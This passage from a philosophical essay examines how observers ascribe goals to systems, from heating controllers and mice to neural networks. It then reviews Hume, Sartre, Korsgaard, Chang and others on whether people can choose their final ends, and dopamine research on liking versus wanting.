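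*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. An observer can imagine an environment in which the system can never succeed. Every behaviour then has the same zero chance of success, so whatever the system does is optimal. Giving the heating controller a reward of zero works the same way.

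They also prove a stronger theorem, that a system's behaviour is *uniquely* optimal for some combination of goal and environment if and only if the behaviour is deterministic. "Uniquely" here means that no other behaviour would do as well for that goal in that environment, so someone who knew the ascribed goal and environment could work out exactly what the system does. In general, many different goals still fit the same behaviour.

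*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves the result in both directions. If a system acts partly at random, its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. When the mixture is optimal, the behaviours it mixes are optimal too, so it is not uniquely best. For the other direction, an observer can take any deterministic behaviour and imagine an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. She could say that the heating controller wants to hear a bell, and believes that the bell may ring at any step but will never ring again once the controller fails to heat a cold room or idle in a warm one. She could ascribe a similar goal to a broken controller that always idles, with a different belief about what silences the bell.

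The theorem compares a system's behaviour with all possible behaviour, and it can fail if memory is limited. For example, a driver may have to take the second of two identical turnings but be unable to remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he takes the first, and if he never turns, he misses both. Among policies that use no memory, the single best is to turn with probability one half at each turning, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

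McGregor and colleagues show that strange ascriptions need not stop fitting as the system receives new information. If memory is unlimited and an ascription fits now, an updated version of it will fit at the next step. The update resembles ordinary learning from evidence, except that it is made as if the system had not yet succeeded. For example, someone who needs to get one message through and can't tell whether it has arrived should plan as if her earlier attempts failed, because her next attempt matters only if they did.

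These results are a problem for anyone who hopes that agents' behaviour has a special form that distinguishes it from everything else. They are less of a problem for Dennett, because his spectator uses a goal to predict moves that she has not seen, whereas the observer in the theorem builds the goal by copying a complete description of how the system would respond to any inputs. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not show which ascriptions are better, and they doubt that it would often help to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does.

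### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It scores how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To calculate it, an observer does the following:

1. She chooses which of the system's actions count as decisions, and writes down a *utility function* that says how good each outcome is.
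2. For every average level of utility that some behaviour could achieve, she finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how successful it is.
3. She picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does.
4. She takes the average logarithm of the probability that this behaviour gives to the system's actions, and subtracts the same figure for random guessing.

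In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese on its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. For a coin toss the average is −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single decision between two options. The maximum is higher for more decisions because they can provide more evidence.

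The measure handles a reward of zero well. If all outcomes are equally good, the most random behaviour is a coin toss, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than guessing, so the score is zero. But the measure doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. That would build in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, that systems tend to pursue what they bring about.

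The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so she has to leave the system's actions out of the goal. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so applying the measure to that text would reveal little about the model.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an artificial agent cross a small grid to a goal in the far corner while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal to cover more squares, the agent's score for that goal fell, because more policies succeed at an easier task. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent went to the nearest of the goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal for which they had computed its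 policy.

The measure has similar difficulty separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. Suppose a nurse works only to buy a house, and can affect whether she gets it only through her wage. She would score at least as high for earning the wage as for buying the house, although the house is her goal.

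### The stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin by changing the mouse example. If there is no cheese, all routes are equally good ways of looking for it, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that is desperate for cheese. If a stone takes the mouse's place, it cannot move, so its behaviour is also the best it could manage. A definition that equated having a goal with doing as well as possible would imply that the stone wants cheese.

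MacDermott and colleagues can answer this with their proof that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may already exclude the stone, but they reply that when there is no cheese, zero is also the highest score available, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a low score shows a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. The measure would also give zero to explorers searching for El Dorado if reaching the city were the only outcome scored. An observer would have to score them on something they could affect, such as visiting the places where people said the city was.

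A harder objection is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these, for example by offering the mouse bread, but there is always a more detailed goal to test. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that two mice competing for the same cheese have to respond to each other's decisions. A model that treats one mouse as the only agent ignores this, and the calculations for more realistic models quickly become too large to carry out.

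Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. It doesn't follow that the score is subjective, because researchers can choose which model to test but not how well it fits. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that these measures may be useful in suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

### Four claims about frames

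Abel and colleagues take a more general view. They argue that whether a system has agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that an observer makes before looking for it. By agency they mean the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which may be less than acting for ends of one's own. They use an account on which agency has four conditions, and make a claim about each:

- *Individuality.* An agent has a boundary, but observers can draw it in different places. When a person uses a stick to feel her way, the stick may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
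- *Source of action.* An agent starts its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. But whether a causal model shows this can depend on which variables the observer puts into it.
- *Normativity.* An agent has goals, but an observer can describe anything as having them. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20. To exclude such cases, she needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
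- *Adaptivity.* An agent changes what it does in response to its inputs. The heating controller adapts if switching between heating and idling counts as a change. It doesn't if only a change of policy counts, since it always does the same thing in a cold room.

The claim about individuality is the least surprising, because an observer who moves the boundary is asking about a different system. The person with her stick and the person without it can both be agents. Abel and colleagues expect this objection and say that their argument does not rest on individuality alone. The other three claims show that an observer can get different answers about the same system. Abel and colleagues argue informally, however, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

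They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having a choice doesn't make it arbitrary. Later they suggest that observers might select frames for their power to predict or explain. If some frames predict or explain much better than others, observers have a good reason to use them.

### Changing the world and looking inside

Some goals that fit a system's past behaviour stop fitting when conditions change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fits the goal of stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

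In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left, while one that only has a habit of turning right will not.

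Interventions can also separate means from ends, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure sometimes cannot do. To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, experimenters can make cheese equally likely on both sides and then change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Running the heater longer when a window is open doesn't count as adapting, because the thermostat still follows the same policy. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the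 same about most artificial systems whose training has finished, because these would usually adapt only if retrained.

This definition has an awkward consequence for animals. Dennett's cuckoo chick might keep pushing eggs out of the nest even if this no longer helped it. For this behaviour, the chick would then be an agent only together with natural selection. Some people will think the definition is too strict, though others may accept that the chick's instinct resembles a thermostat.

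Interventions have other limits. They work only if the system can learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents assumes that these agents always respond optimally. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. The method cannot distinguish a system that maximises a reward from one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, because both adapt in exactly the same way.

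Looking inside the system might help. One heating controller could contain only the instructions "if cold, heat" and "if warm, idle". Another could contain a model of the room, calculate the values 8.9 and 8.01, and choose the larger. They behave the same way, but only the second uses anything like the observer's reward. An engineer could still call its numbers penalties with the sign reversed, but it would be comparing future warmth with fuel under either description.

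Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can, in general, read a system's goals from its internals. Different systems can pursue the same goal with different machinery, and a system need not represent its whole goal. A mouse, for example, could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. To test their doubt, they trained up to a thousand small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell which task each network had learned from its internal numbers, or *weights*. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reading goals from internals, because they acknowledge that their choice of program may explain the failure. Raw weights are also hard to compare, because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. An investigator can learn more by watching what the units do while the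 network works on a task.

### Relative without being arbitrary

The goal an observer ascribes to a system can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. In the same way, a passenger walking along a train may move at 5 kilometres an hour relative to her seat and 105 relative to the platform, but her speed is fixed once the reference point is chosen. Once an observer has decided where the controller ends, which outcomes to consider and what counts as a good prediction, it is a matter of fact which goal gives the best predictions.

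The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. In economists' standard theories of rational choice, a simple rule also connects any two sets of numbers that represent the same person's preferences, much as a formula connects Celsius and Fahrenheit. But McGregor and colleagues note that very different kinds of goal and belief, in combination, can fit the same system. No obvious rule converts the goal of keeping a room warm into the goal of hearing a bell.

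A defender of ascribed goals therefore has to claim that some goals are better than others, not that they are all versions of one goal. There is often good reason to think so. The warmth goal predicts that an adaptable controller will stop pressing the "heat" button if the heater starts to cool the room, while the bell goal, as stated, predicts that it will keep pressing. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler and the controller stops, the observer has learned a fact about the controller that she did not decide.

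This also answers part of Bedau's objection to theories that make goals depend on people's interests, since a description could predict well even if nobody ever used it. But people's interests may still affect which predictions count as worth making.

If two goals predict a system's behavior equally well under every possible change, Dennett would say that no further fact determines which one is correct, as he does about Jones and the schmorses. Searle would answer that a person may know what she wants even if no observer could work it out.

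They would also disagree about what a successful prediction establishes. A biologist can predict that a gene which disables rival sperm will spread by asking what the gene would do if it wanted more copies of itself. This works well, but few people conclude that the gene wants anything. Searle would call its goal a figure of speech. A follower of Dennett could say that the gene differs from a person only in how much the intentional stance adds to other ways of predicting it. For a gene, a biologist can predict nearly as well by counting copies.

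## Choosing an end

The twenty-year-old deciding between nursing and boatbuilding wouldn't learn what to do by predicting her own decision as an observer would. She might notice that she has read three books about hospitals this year and none about boats, and conclude that she will probably become a nurse, but she could still apply to the boatyard. She needs a ground for preferring one career to the other. According to premise 2 of the argument against choosing all the way down, without a ground she can only pick, and picking would give her no purpose.

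### What reason can settle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. This is true of a doctor on her rounds, but she once had to decide whether to become a doctor. Many scholars think Aristotle can allow for this, because his phrase for what contributes to an end covers its parts as well as the means to it. Someone who wants to live well has to work out what living well consists of, and practicing medicine might be part of it. On this reading, she can deliberate about whether to become a doctor but not about whether to live well.

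David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because illness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume concluded that reason can never account for people's ultimate ends, which appeal to their feelings instead. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell's blunter claim that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

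Hume thought people have grounds for choosing their ends. The man who exercises has one, his hatred of pain, though he didn't arrive at it by reasoning. A follower of Hume can also give reflection a large role. As Reath explains in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, a person can use it to imagine her options accurately and find out how strongly each one attracts her. The twenty-year-old could follow a nurse through a night shift and discover that she minds the hours much more than the blood. She would then have learned something relevant to her choice, even if that choice ultimately depends on her feelings.

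### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann‐Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). They say a person picks when she can't have both options, would rather have one of them than neither, and doesn't prefer either to the other. A shopper facing identical tins of soup meets all three conditions, but if one is dented and she avoids it, she is choosing because she prefers the others.

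The shopper wants soup, so she has a reason to take a tin, but no reason to take this one rather than another. She already had a purpose when she walked into the shop, so picking a tin doesn't give her one. The parallel case for ends would be someone who has a good reason to have some end or other but no reason to prefer this one.

Ullmann‐Margalit thinks that people pick all the time, and that modern life would be much harder if they tried to choose instead. She also suggests that picking may be at the core of what people are. If every chain of reasons stops somewhere, perhaps people picked whatever it stops at. But Hume's view seems more plausible for some ends. People find that they hate pain without having chosen to, and they were never indifferent between being in pain and being free of it, as picking would require.

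In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a brute desire, following a hunch, or tossing a coin. So someone who tosses a coin between nursing and boatbuilding isn't strictly picking, since she lets the coin decide. This makes little difference to premise 2, because the coin gives her no ground for thinking nursing is the better career. But the distinction between picking and acting on a brute desire does matter. If she goes to sea because she has always longed to, Hume would say she has a ground, even if she can't defend the longing.

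### The student and the paper knife

Jean-Paul Sartre gave the best-known argument that people have no purpose until they choose one. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he contrasted a person with a paper knife, whose maker knew its purpose before making it. If there is no God, he argued, nobody had such a plan for human beings, so a person exists first and only later makes herself into something by what she does. He also denied that human nature, moral rules or her own feelings could settle her purpose in advance.

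Sartre's example was a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the fighting of 1940, and his mother lived only for her remaining son. He could stay with her or try to reach England and join the Free French forces. Sartre thought that no moral doctrine could settle the choice. The student couldn't rely on his feelings either, because the only way to prove that he loved his mother enough to stay was to stay. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose, which meant inventing an answer.

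The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that this example counts against Sartre. The student is in agony because his mother and his country both have a claim on him before he chooses. If his choice created these claims, he could end the dilemma by deciding that one of them no longer counted. He could also create an equally terrible dilemma about whether to go out for ice cream. Charles Taylor accepted that a person can choose between two things he already values without a rule for ranking them, but denied that anyone can choose all their values this way. Someone who set aside everything he valued would have no basis for choosing and would just be picking an option arbitrarily.

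Sartre could accept that the claims exist before the choice and reply that the student still decides how much each one matters. Something similar seems true of the twenty-year-old, who already cares about sick people and about well-made things, but caring about both doesn't settle how much of her life to give to each. This position is weaker than the one Sartre illustrated with the paper knife, because she starts with values and only has to decide what to do about them. Charles Taylor could agree with most of it. His objection supports the point in premise 2 that selecting with no ground at all is only picking, but it doesn't show that the values she starts with are enough to determine a career.

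### A regress of conditions

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard agrees with Sartre that things don't have value independently of the people who value them, but she doesn't think this makes choice arbitrary. In 1986 she published an argument, which she attributes to Kant, that rational choice gives ends their value. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant's text contains any such argument, but it is worth assessing whoever first thought of it. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* divides it into six steps, which run roughly as follows:

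1. Anyone who pursues an end takes it to be objectively good, meaning that it is good without condition, or good on some condition that holds.
2. A thing that attracts someone is good only if it would satisfy somebody's inclination.
3. Satisfying an inclination is good only if it contributes to the person's happiness.
4. A person's happiness is good only if she has a morally good will.
5. So a fully rational choice makes its object good, and not the other way round.
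6. So the power of rational choice is the source of all other value, and is good without condition.

If the twenty-year-old decides on nursing, then by step 1 she takes nursing to be good. By step 2, it is good because she wants to do it. But people want many things that are bad for them. *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument* (Kahn, 2023) gives the example of someone with gout who wants red meat. So by step 3, nursing must also make her happy, and by step 4, she must deserve to be happy. The search for conditions ends with her own rational will.

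Philosophers dispute all of the first four steps. A man who tries to ruin a rival may say that he knows this is bad and doesn't care. As Kahn explains, anyone who accepts step 1 must say he is confused or lying. A hedonist would reject step 3 and say that pleasure is good even if it doesn't contribute to anyone's overall happiness. A utilitarian would reject step 4 and say that the happiness of bad people counts too.

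The later steps also have problems. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* uses the example of ordering a pizza, which is good if the person needs to eat, will enjoy it and hasn't stolen it. The same facts make ordering it rational, so one could equally say that the pizza's goodness makes the choice rational, which reverses step 5. Even if step 5 is true, only choosing *well* would confer value. If the twenty-year-old became a boatbuilder in a fit of temper, to spite her mother, she would be using her power of choice, but by the argument's own standard she wouldn't make boatbuilding good. The argument needs a way to tell good choices from bad ones but doesn't supply one.

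Step 6 also depends on a principle that many readers have doubted. Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes the key claim that rational nature "must itself be something of unconditional value" if it is to be the source of all other value. But a condition need not share the property it makes possible. Plants need sunlight to live, for example, even though sunlight isn't alive.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives a different reason for this step and no longer relies on the general principle. People usually show that they value someone by treating that person's interests as important. The twenty-year-old treats her own interest in nursing as important enough to act on simply because it is hers. Korsgaard argues that this shows she values herself. On this version, things have value because people value them.

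This is a better argument, but it doesn't help the twenty-year-old decide, because building boats would show just as well that she values herself. If the argument works, it explains only why her career will matter once she has chosen it.

### Whether a chooser needs something to go by

Donald Regan, a legal philosopher at the University of Michigan, replied to the Kantian argument in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002). He objected that if nothing has value before a person chooses it, she has no basis for choosing. It is hard to see why exercising her power of choice should be valuable if one selection is as good as any other.

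Regan (2003), in *How to Be a Moorean*, develops a positive argument from the same worry. He accepts Korsgaard's view that a creature isn't really choosing its actions if brute desires produce all of them, and he argues that adding more desires doesn't help. The twenty-year-old wants to relieve pain, and may also want to be the kind of person who wants this, but she can ask whether either desire is worth acting on. Another desire can't settle this, because she could ask the same about it. Regan concludes that anyone who sees herself as an agent has to believe in a standard of goodness that doesn't depend on what she wants.

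Regan adds that she needs to believe in this standard only for practical purposes. When she thinks as a scientist, she may find no place for it in the world. This makes his view easier to accept but weakens it as an answer to Hume. Even if she has to believe in the standard to think of herself as an agent, it doesn't follow that the standard exists, and Regan admits that a conflict between practical and scientific thinking would be serious. The standard may also not be enough for her to choose a career. Nursing and boatbuilding both seem good, so it would rule out a career in fraud but wouldn't settle which of the two she should take up.

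The best Kantian reply is that she can go by her own interests. Reath divides setting an end into evaluating it and then committing to it. In her case, evaluation means stating what appeals to her about nursing, checking whether she still thinks so a month later, and comparing her judgement with other people's. Reath argues that a good reason is whatever survives a properly conducted evaluation, and that these checks don't detect values that were there already. She therefore starts from her interests and uses reason to decide which of them count.

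This answers the charge that she has no basis for her choice. Regan could still ask why it matters that a judgement is stable or that other people share it, since a fanatic's judgement can be stable and shared by everyone in his village. Reath would say that anyone who deliberates about ends is already trying to meet these constraints, because meeting them is part of deliberating well. Someone who didn't care whether her judgement would last a week would hardly be deliberating about a career. But this shows only that people who deliberate aim at stable judgements, not that those judgements are correct.

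Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, describes a similar objection from the philosopher Paul Guyer. If someone has to value rational choice because she couldn't be an agent otherwise, we can ask why she should care about being an agent. Any answer seems to treat something as valuable from the start. Erkan thinks an amended version of the theory can avoid the objection. One possible reply is that a person who asks the question is already deciding what to care about, so she is an agent before she has an answer.

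The Kantian reply also works only for people who have some interests. Langton (2007) discusses a woman called Maria who values neither other things nor herself. If nothing appealed to Maria, she could follow the procedure perfectly and end up with no careers to evaluate. Most people aren't in her position, but her case suggests that reason can test the grounds of a choice without supplying the first one, which is close to what Hume thought.

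### Reasons to acquire an end

Schmidtz tries to show how someone could have a reason to adopt a final end. Philosophers distinguish final ends from means and from *constitutive* ends. If a woman wants to look after people and nursing is her way of doing so, nursing is a constitutive end. Schmidtz adds the *maieutic* end (from the Greek word for midwifery), which someone achieves by coming to have other ends. Settling on a career is an example.

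His main case is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants goals to pursue. She decides that becoming a surgeon would give her the career she wants, and goes to medical school. Later she pursues surgery for its own sake. Choosing surgery was a means to her maieutic end, so she had a reason to choose it, even though surgery became a final end.

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from her reasons for *pursuing* it, so Kate can choose surgery as a means to having a career and still pursue it as a final end. He says that he himself may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a research university, but it would be strange to conclude that he couldn't want to write after he retires. Whether people's reasons change in this way is a psychological question that the definitions of the terms can't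 settle.

He also points out that Kate's earlier end, finding a career, goes away once she achieves it, though she may still value having one. Similarly, the owner of a parked car values it but has to chase it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Surgery becomes Kate's goal when she no longer needs to find a career. If it were only a means to having one, it would lose its point then.

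This gives the twenty-year-old a reason to settle on something, but boatbuilding would settle her career just as well as nursing. Like the shopper, she has a ground for choosing some option rather than none, but so far no ground for choosing one over another. The phrase "selecting an end on no ground" in premise 2 covers both this case and one in which she has no ground for having any end. It is much easier to believe that picking is futile in the second case.

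How she expects to change may give her another reason to choose. Schmidtz imagines a student who feels ambivalent about every subject but expects to come to see philosophy as good in itself, and chooses it for that reason. Similarly, the twenty-year-old might expect to become absorbed in nursing but not in boats. But expecting to become devoted to something can't be enough reason to choose it. If a pill would make her devoted to counting blades of grass, she would probably refuse it, because she doesn't think grass is worth the devotion. She has to judge her future attitude by what she already cares about.

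Schmidtz accepts that people begin with some ends they never chose, such as surviving and being good at what they do. They don't need a reason to have these ends, though they would need one to give them up. His theory therefore shows that people can choose some final ends for a reason, but not that they can choose all their ends this way.

### When the reasons run out

Suppose the twenty-year-old has thought about everything relevant and still can't say that either career is better. The American philosopher Ruth Chang thinks it would usually be a mistake for her to conclude that they are equally good and toss a coin. If they were equally good, an extra £200 a year from the hospital would make that career the better choice. But the offer would probably bring her no closer to a decision. Chang concludes that such options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is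 better and they aren't equal.

Some philosophers would say instead that one career is better but she doesn't know which, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case. On any of these views, she differs from the shopper, who is indifferent between the tins.

Chang holds that when the reasons her options give her don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to one option. If the twenty-year-old commits herself to nursing, she gains a new reason to become a nurse. Chang thinks people partly make themselves who they are in this way. This resembles what Sartre told his student, but it avoids Charles Taylor's objection, because the earlier reasons limit what a commitment can do. The twenty-year-old can't make it sensible to spend her life counting grass by committing herself to it, since she already has better reasons to do other things.

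Reath has a similar view. When someone adopts an end after evaluating it, she gains an additional reason to pursue it, including a reason to take some effective means to it. The reason lasts until she gives up the commitment, so a nursing student who merely doesn't feel like revising anatomy still has a reason to do it. One might doubt that this is much of a reason if she could give up the commitment whenever she liked, but a chess player who can resign at any time still has a reason to protect her king while she is playing.

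The basis for her commitment is less clear. If she had a decisive reason to commit to nursing rather than boats, her reasons wouldn't have run out. A defender of premise 2 could say that she picked nursing and then became determined about it. That may be accurate, but if determination can give her a reason to pursue an option she picked, it is no longer obvious that picking can't lead to a purpose.

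### Asking a better-informed self

The twenty-year-old might hope to avoid all this by asking what she would want if she knew more. On one popular theory, what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. This version might have all the relevant information, imagine it vividly and make no errors of reasoning. The theory allows her to be wrong about what to value without requiring values independent of her.

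This works well for some mistakes. She may think that nurses spend most of their time talking to patients, and a better-informed version of herself would know about the paperwork. But the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it doesn't spare people from deciding what to value, because there are many ways to idealise someone and they may give different answers. Suppose her adviser is a version of herself who has lived both lives. She might find boats trivial if she nursed first, or hospitals unbearable if she built boats first, without making a factual mistake in either case. A version who knew everything would need a mind so unlike a human one that the twenty-year-old might not understand its advice, let alone trust it.

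She needs a way to decide which version has authority. If she uses her present attitudes, she is relying on the same conflicting attitudes she hoped idealisation would sort out. If she uses her idealised attitudes, she is arguing in a circle, since she has to know which idealisation is right before she can consult them. Carlsmith concludes that her hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them.

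A defender of the theory could hope that the different versions would agree. If nearly every sensible way of informing her led to nursing, she would be stubborn to say that the question was still open. Carlsmith's argument matters most if the versions disagree, which seems likely in a case like hers, where both careers suit her and each would change what she cares about.

### Whether a picked end can become a real one

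Suppose the twenty-year-old gives up and tosses a coin, and it comes up nursing. The next morning she fills in an application for nursing college. She is trying to become a nurse, so it would be odd to say she has no purpose in applying.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that her end is still to have a career, and that nursing is only her way of getting one. We could test this by seeing what she does if the college rejects her. If she doesn't much mind and calls the boatyard instead, the defender is right. If she retakes her exams and applies again, nursing itself seems to have become her end, or to have started to. The test isn't perfect, because she might also try again out of pride.

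Suppose she has nursed devotedly for forty years. She has sat with dying patients, trained younger nurses, and become good at calming frightened children. Then the friend who tossed the coin confesses that it had two heads. She might be angry with him, but she would have no reason to think her work had been pointless. The toss explains how she came to nursing, but she has other reasons for carrying on. Similarly, the boatbuilder whose parents chose his trade can have a purpose of his own, although he didn't begin with one.

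People often acquire ends without a clear moment of choice. Reath notes that someone may drift into an activity, find that it has become important to her, and only then decide to take it seriously. When the nurse looks back after ten years and decides to stay, she has grounds that she lacked on the day of the toss, and she has now chosen the end that she had only selected by chance.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that an end that began with picking can never be a real purpose. A more defensible version would be that picking an end gives a person no reason to prefer it, and that the end becomes her own only if she goes on to pursue it for its own sake.

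The first half of the argument's conclusion still holds after this change. A purpose that began with a coin toss isn't wholly a matter of choice, because nobody chose it at the start. If the nurse later chooses it because she is attached to her patients, she didn't choose that attachment, or at least the argument gives no reason to think she did.

The change matters more for the second half, according to which a system that likes nothing can choose no purpose. Picking an end and pursuing it would give such a system a purpose it didn't choose. But picking, as Ullmann‐Margalit and Morgenbesser define it, also requires preferring one of the options to neither, as the shopper wants soup and the twenty-year-old wants a career. If nothing can have such a preference without liking something, a system that likes nothing can't pick either. It could still end up doing one thing and not another, but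 only in the way a marble balanced on a ridge ends up rolling down one side.

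## Liking, and whether choosing an end depends on it

Premise 3 of the argument that choices cannot be based on further choices indefinitely is that a choice is ultimately based on something the chooser likes, and that nobody chooses what to like. It generalises from cases like the nurse's unchosen attachment to her patients.

### Four attitudes that usually go together

A keen swimmer usually likes swimming, wants to swim, values it enough to refuse work on Tuesday evenings, and judges it good, meaning that she believes it is good. But these attitudes can come apart:

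- A man enjoys every concert his wife takes him to. If she stops buying tickets, he stays at home and doesn't miss them. He likes concerts but doesn't want to go.
- A smoker craves a cigarette, lights it and gets no pleasure from it. He wants it but doesn't like it.
- A woman visits her bad-tempered father every Sunday and turns down weekend work to do so. She values the visits but doesn't like them.
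- A student believes that Latin is well worth learning, but he has never opened the textbook and wouldn't mind if his school dropped the subject. He judges it good but doesn't value it.

Liking can mean a feeling, such as the pleasure of getting into warm water. It can also mean any state with the same effects, such as making an animal swallow a food and come back for more. Psychologists often put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the underlying brain processes. *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Patrick Anselme and Mike Robinson, 2015) describes a common view that these processes take place deep in the brain and are unconscious. If so, a rat's brain could "like" sugar while the rat felt nothing. Experiments on rats measure reactions, so they can more easily show what liking does than whether a rat feels it.

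### Rats that stop looking for food

The dominant theory of pleasure in the 1980s fits addiction badly. It held that dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to one another, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts that the American psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson believed this themselves at first. But repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If the theory were right, users would then get more pleasure from each dose and could take less, which nobody thought was what happened to addicts.

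In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested the theory by using a poison that kills dopamine cells to remove up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats with this kind of damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them.

A rat that won't look for food can still show whether it likes a taste. Researchers put a liquid straight into its mouth and film its face. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes one version of this test, in which a tube delivers 1 millilitre of weak sugar solution over one minute. The researchers count how often the rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, both signs that it likes the taste. Bitter liquids such as quinine make rats gape.

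Berridge and Robinson used this method in three experiments. In the first, the rats without dopamine reacted normally to sugar and quinine. In the second, they still learned to dislike a taste that was paired with illness. In the third, diazepam, a sedative that makes rats react to tastes with more pleasure, had its usual effect on them. Berridge and Robinson concluded that rats need dopamine to want food, but not to like it or to learn new likes and dislikes.

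Other ways of measuring liking give a different result. Rats lick a spout in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when researchers dilute the sugar. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors also shortens them, as if it had made the sugar less pleasant. A defender of Berridge and Robinson can answer with a point from *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*. To lick a spout, a rat has to approach it and choose to drink, so the bursts could shorten because the rat wants the sugar less. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the liquid straight into the rat's mouth.

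In the experiment on learned dislikes, the rat's reaction to a taste changed with its experience of that taste, so the reaction is more than a fixed response to a chemical. This partly answers the objection that sticking out a tongue is a reflex, which might continue after the pleasure had gone, but it doesn't show that the rat feels anything.

If the facial reactions do measure liking, then liking something isn't enough to make an animal pursue it. This is consistent with premise 3, which is only that choosing an end requires liking. A smoker who craves cigarettes he doesn't enjoy is a more plausible counterexample, though a craving is a doubtful basis for a choice. He may wish he didn't have it, and if he smokes against his own judgement, he has hardly chosen smoking as an end. He may also have enjoyed his first cigarettes, in which case liking helped to start the habit.

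### Rats that have to taste the food first

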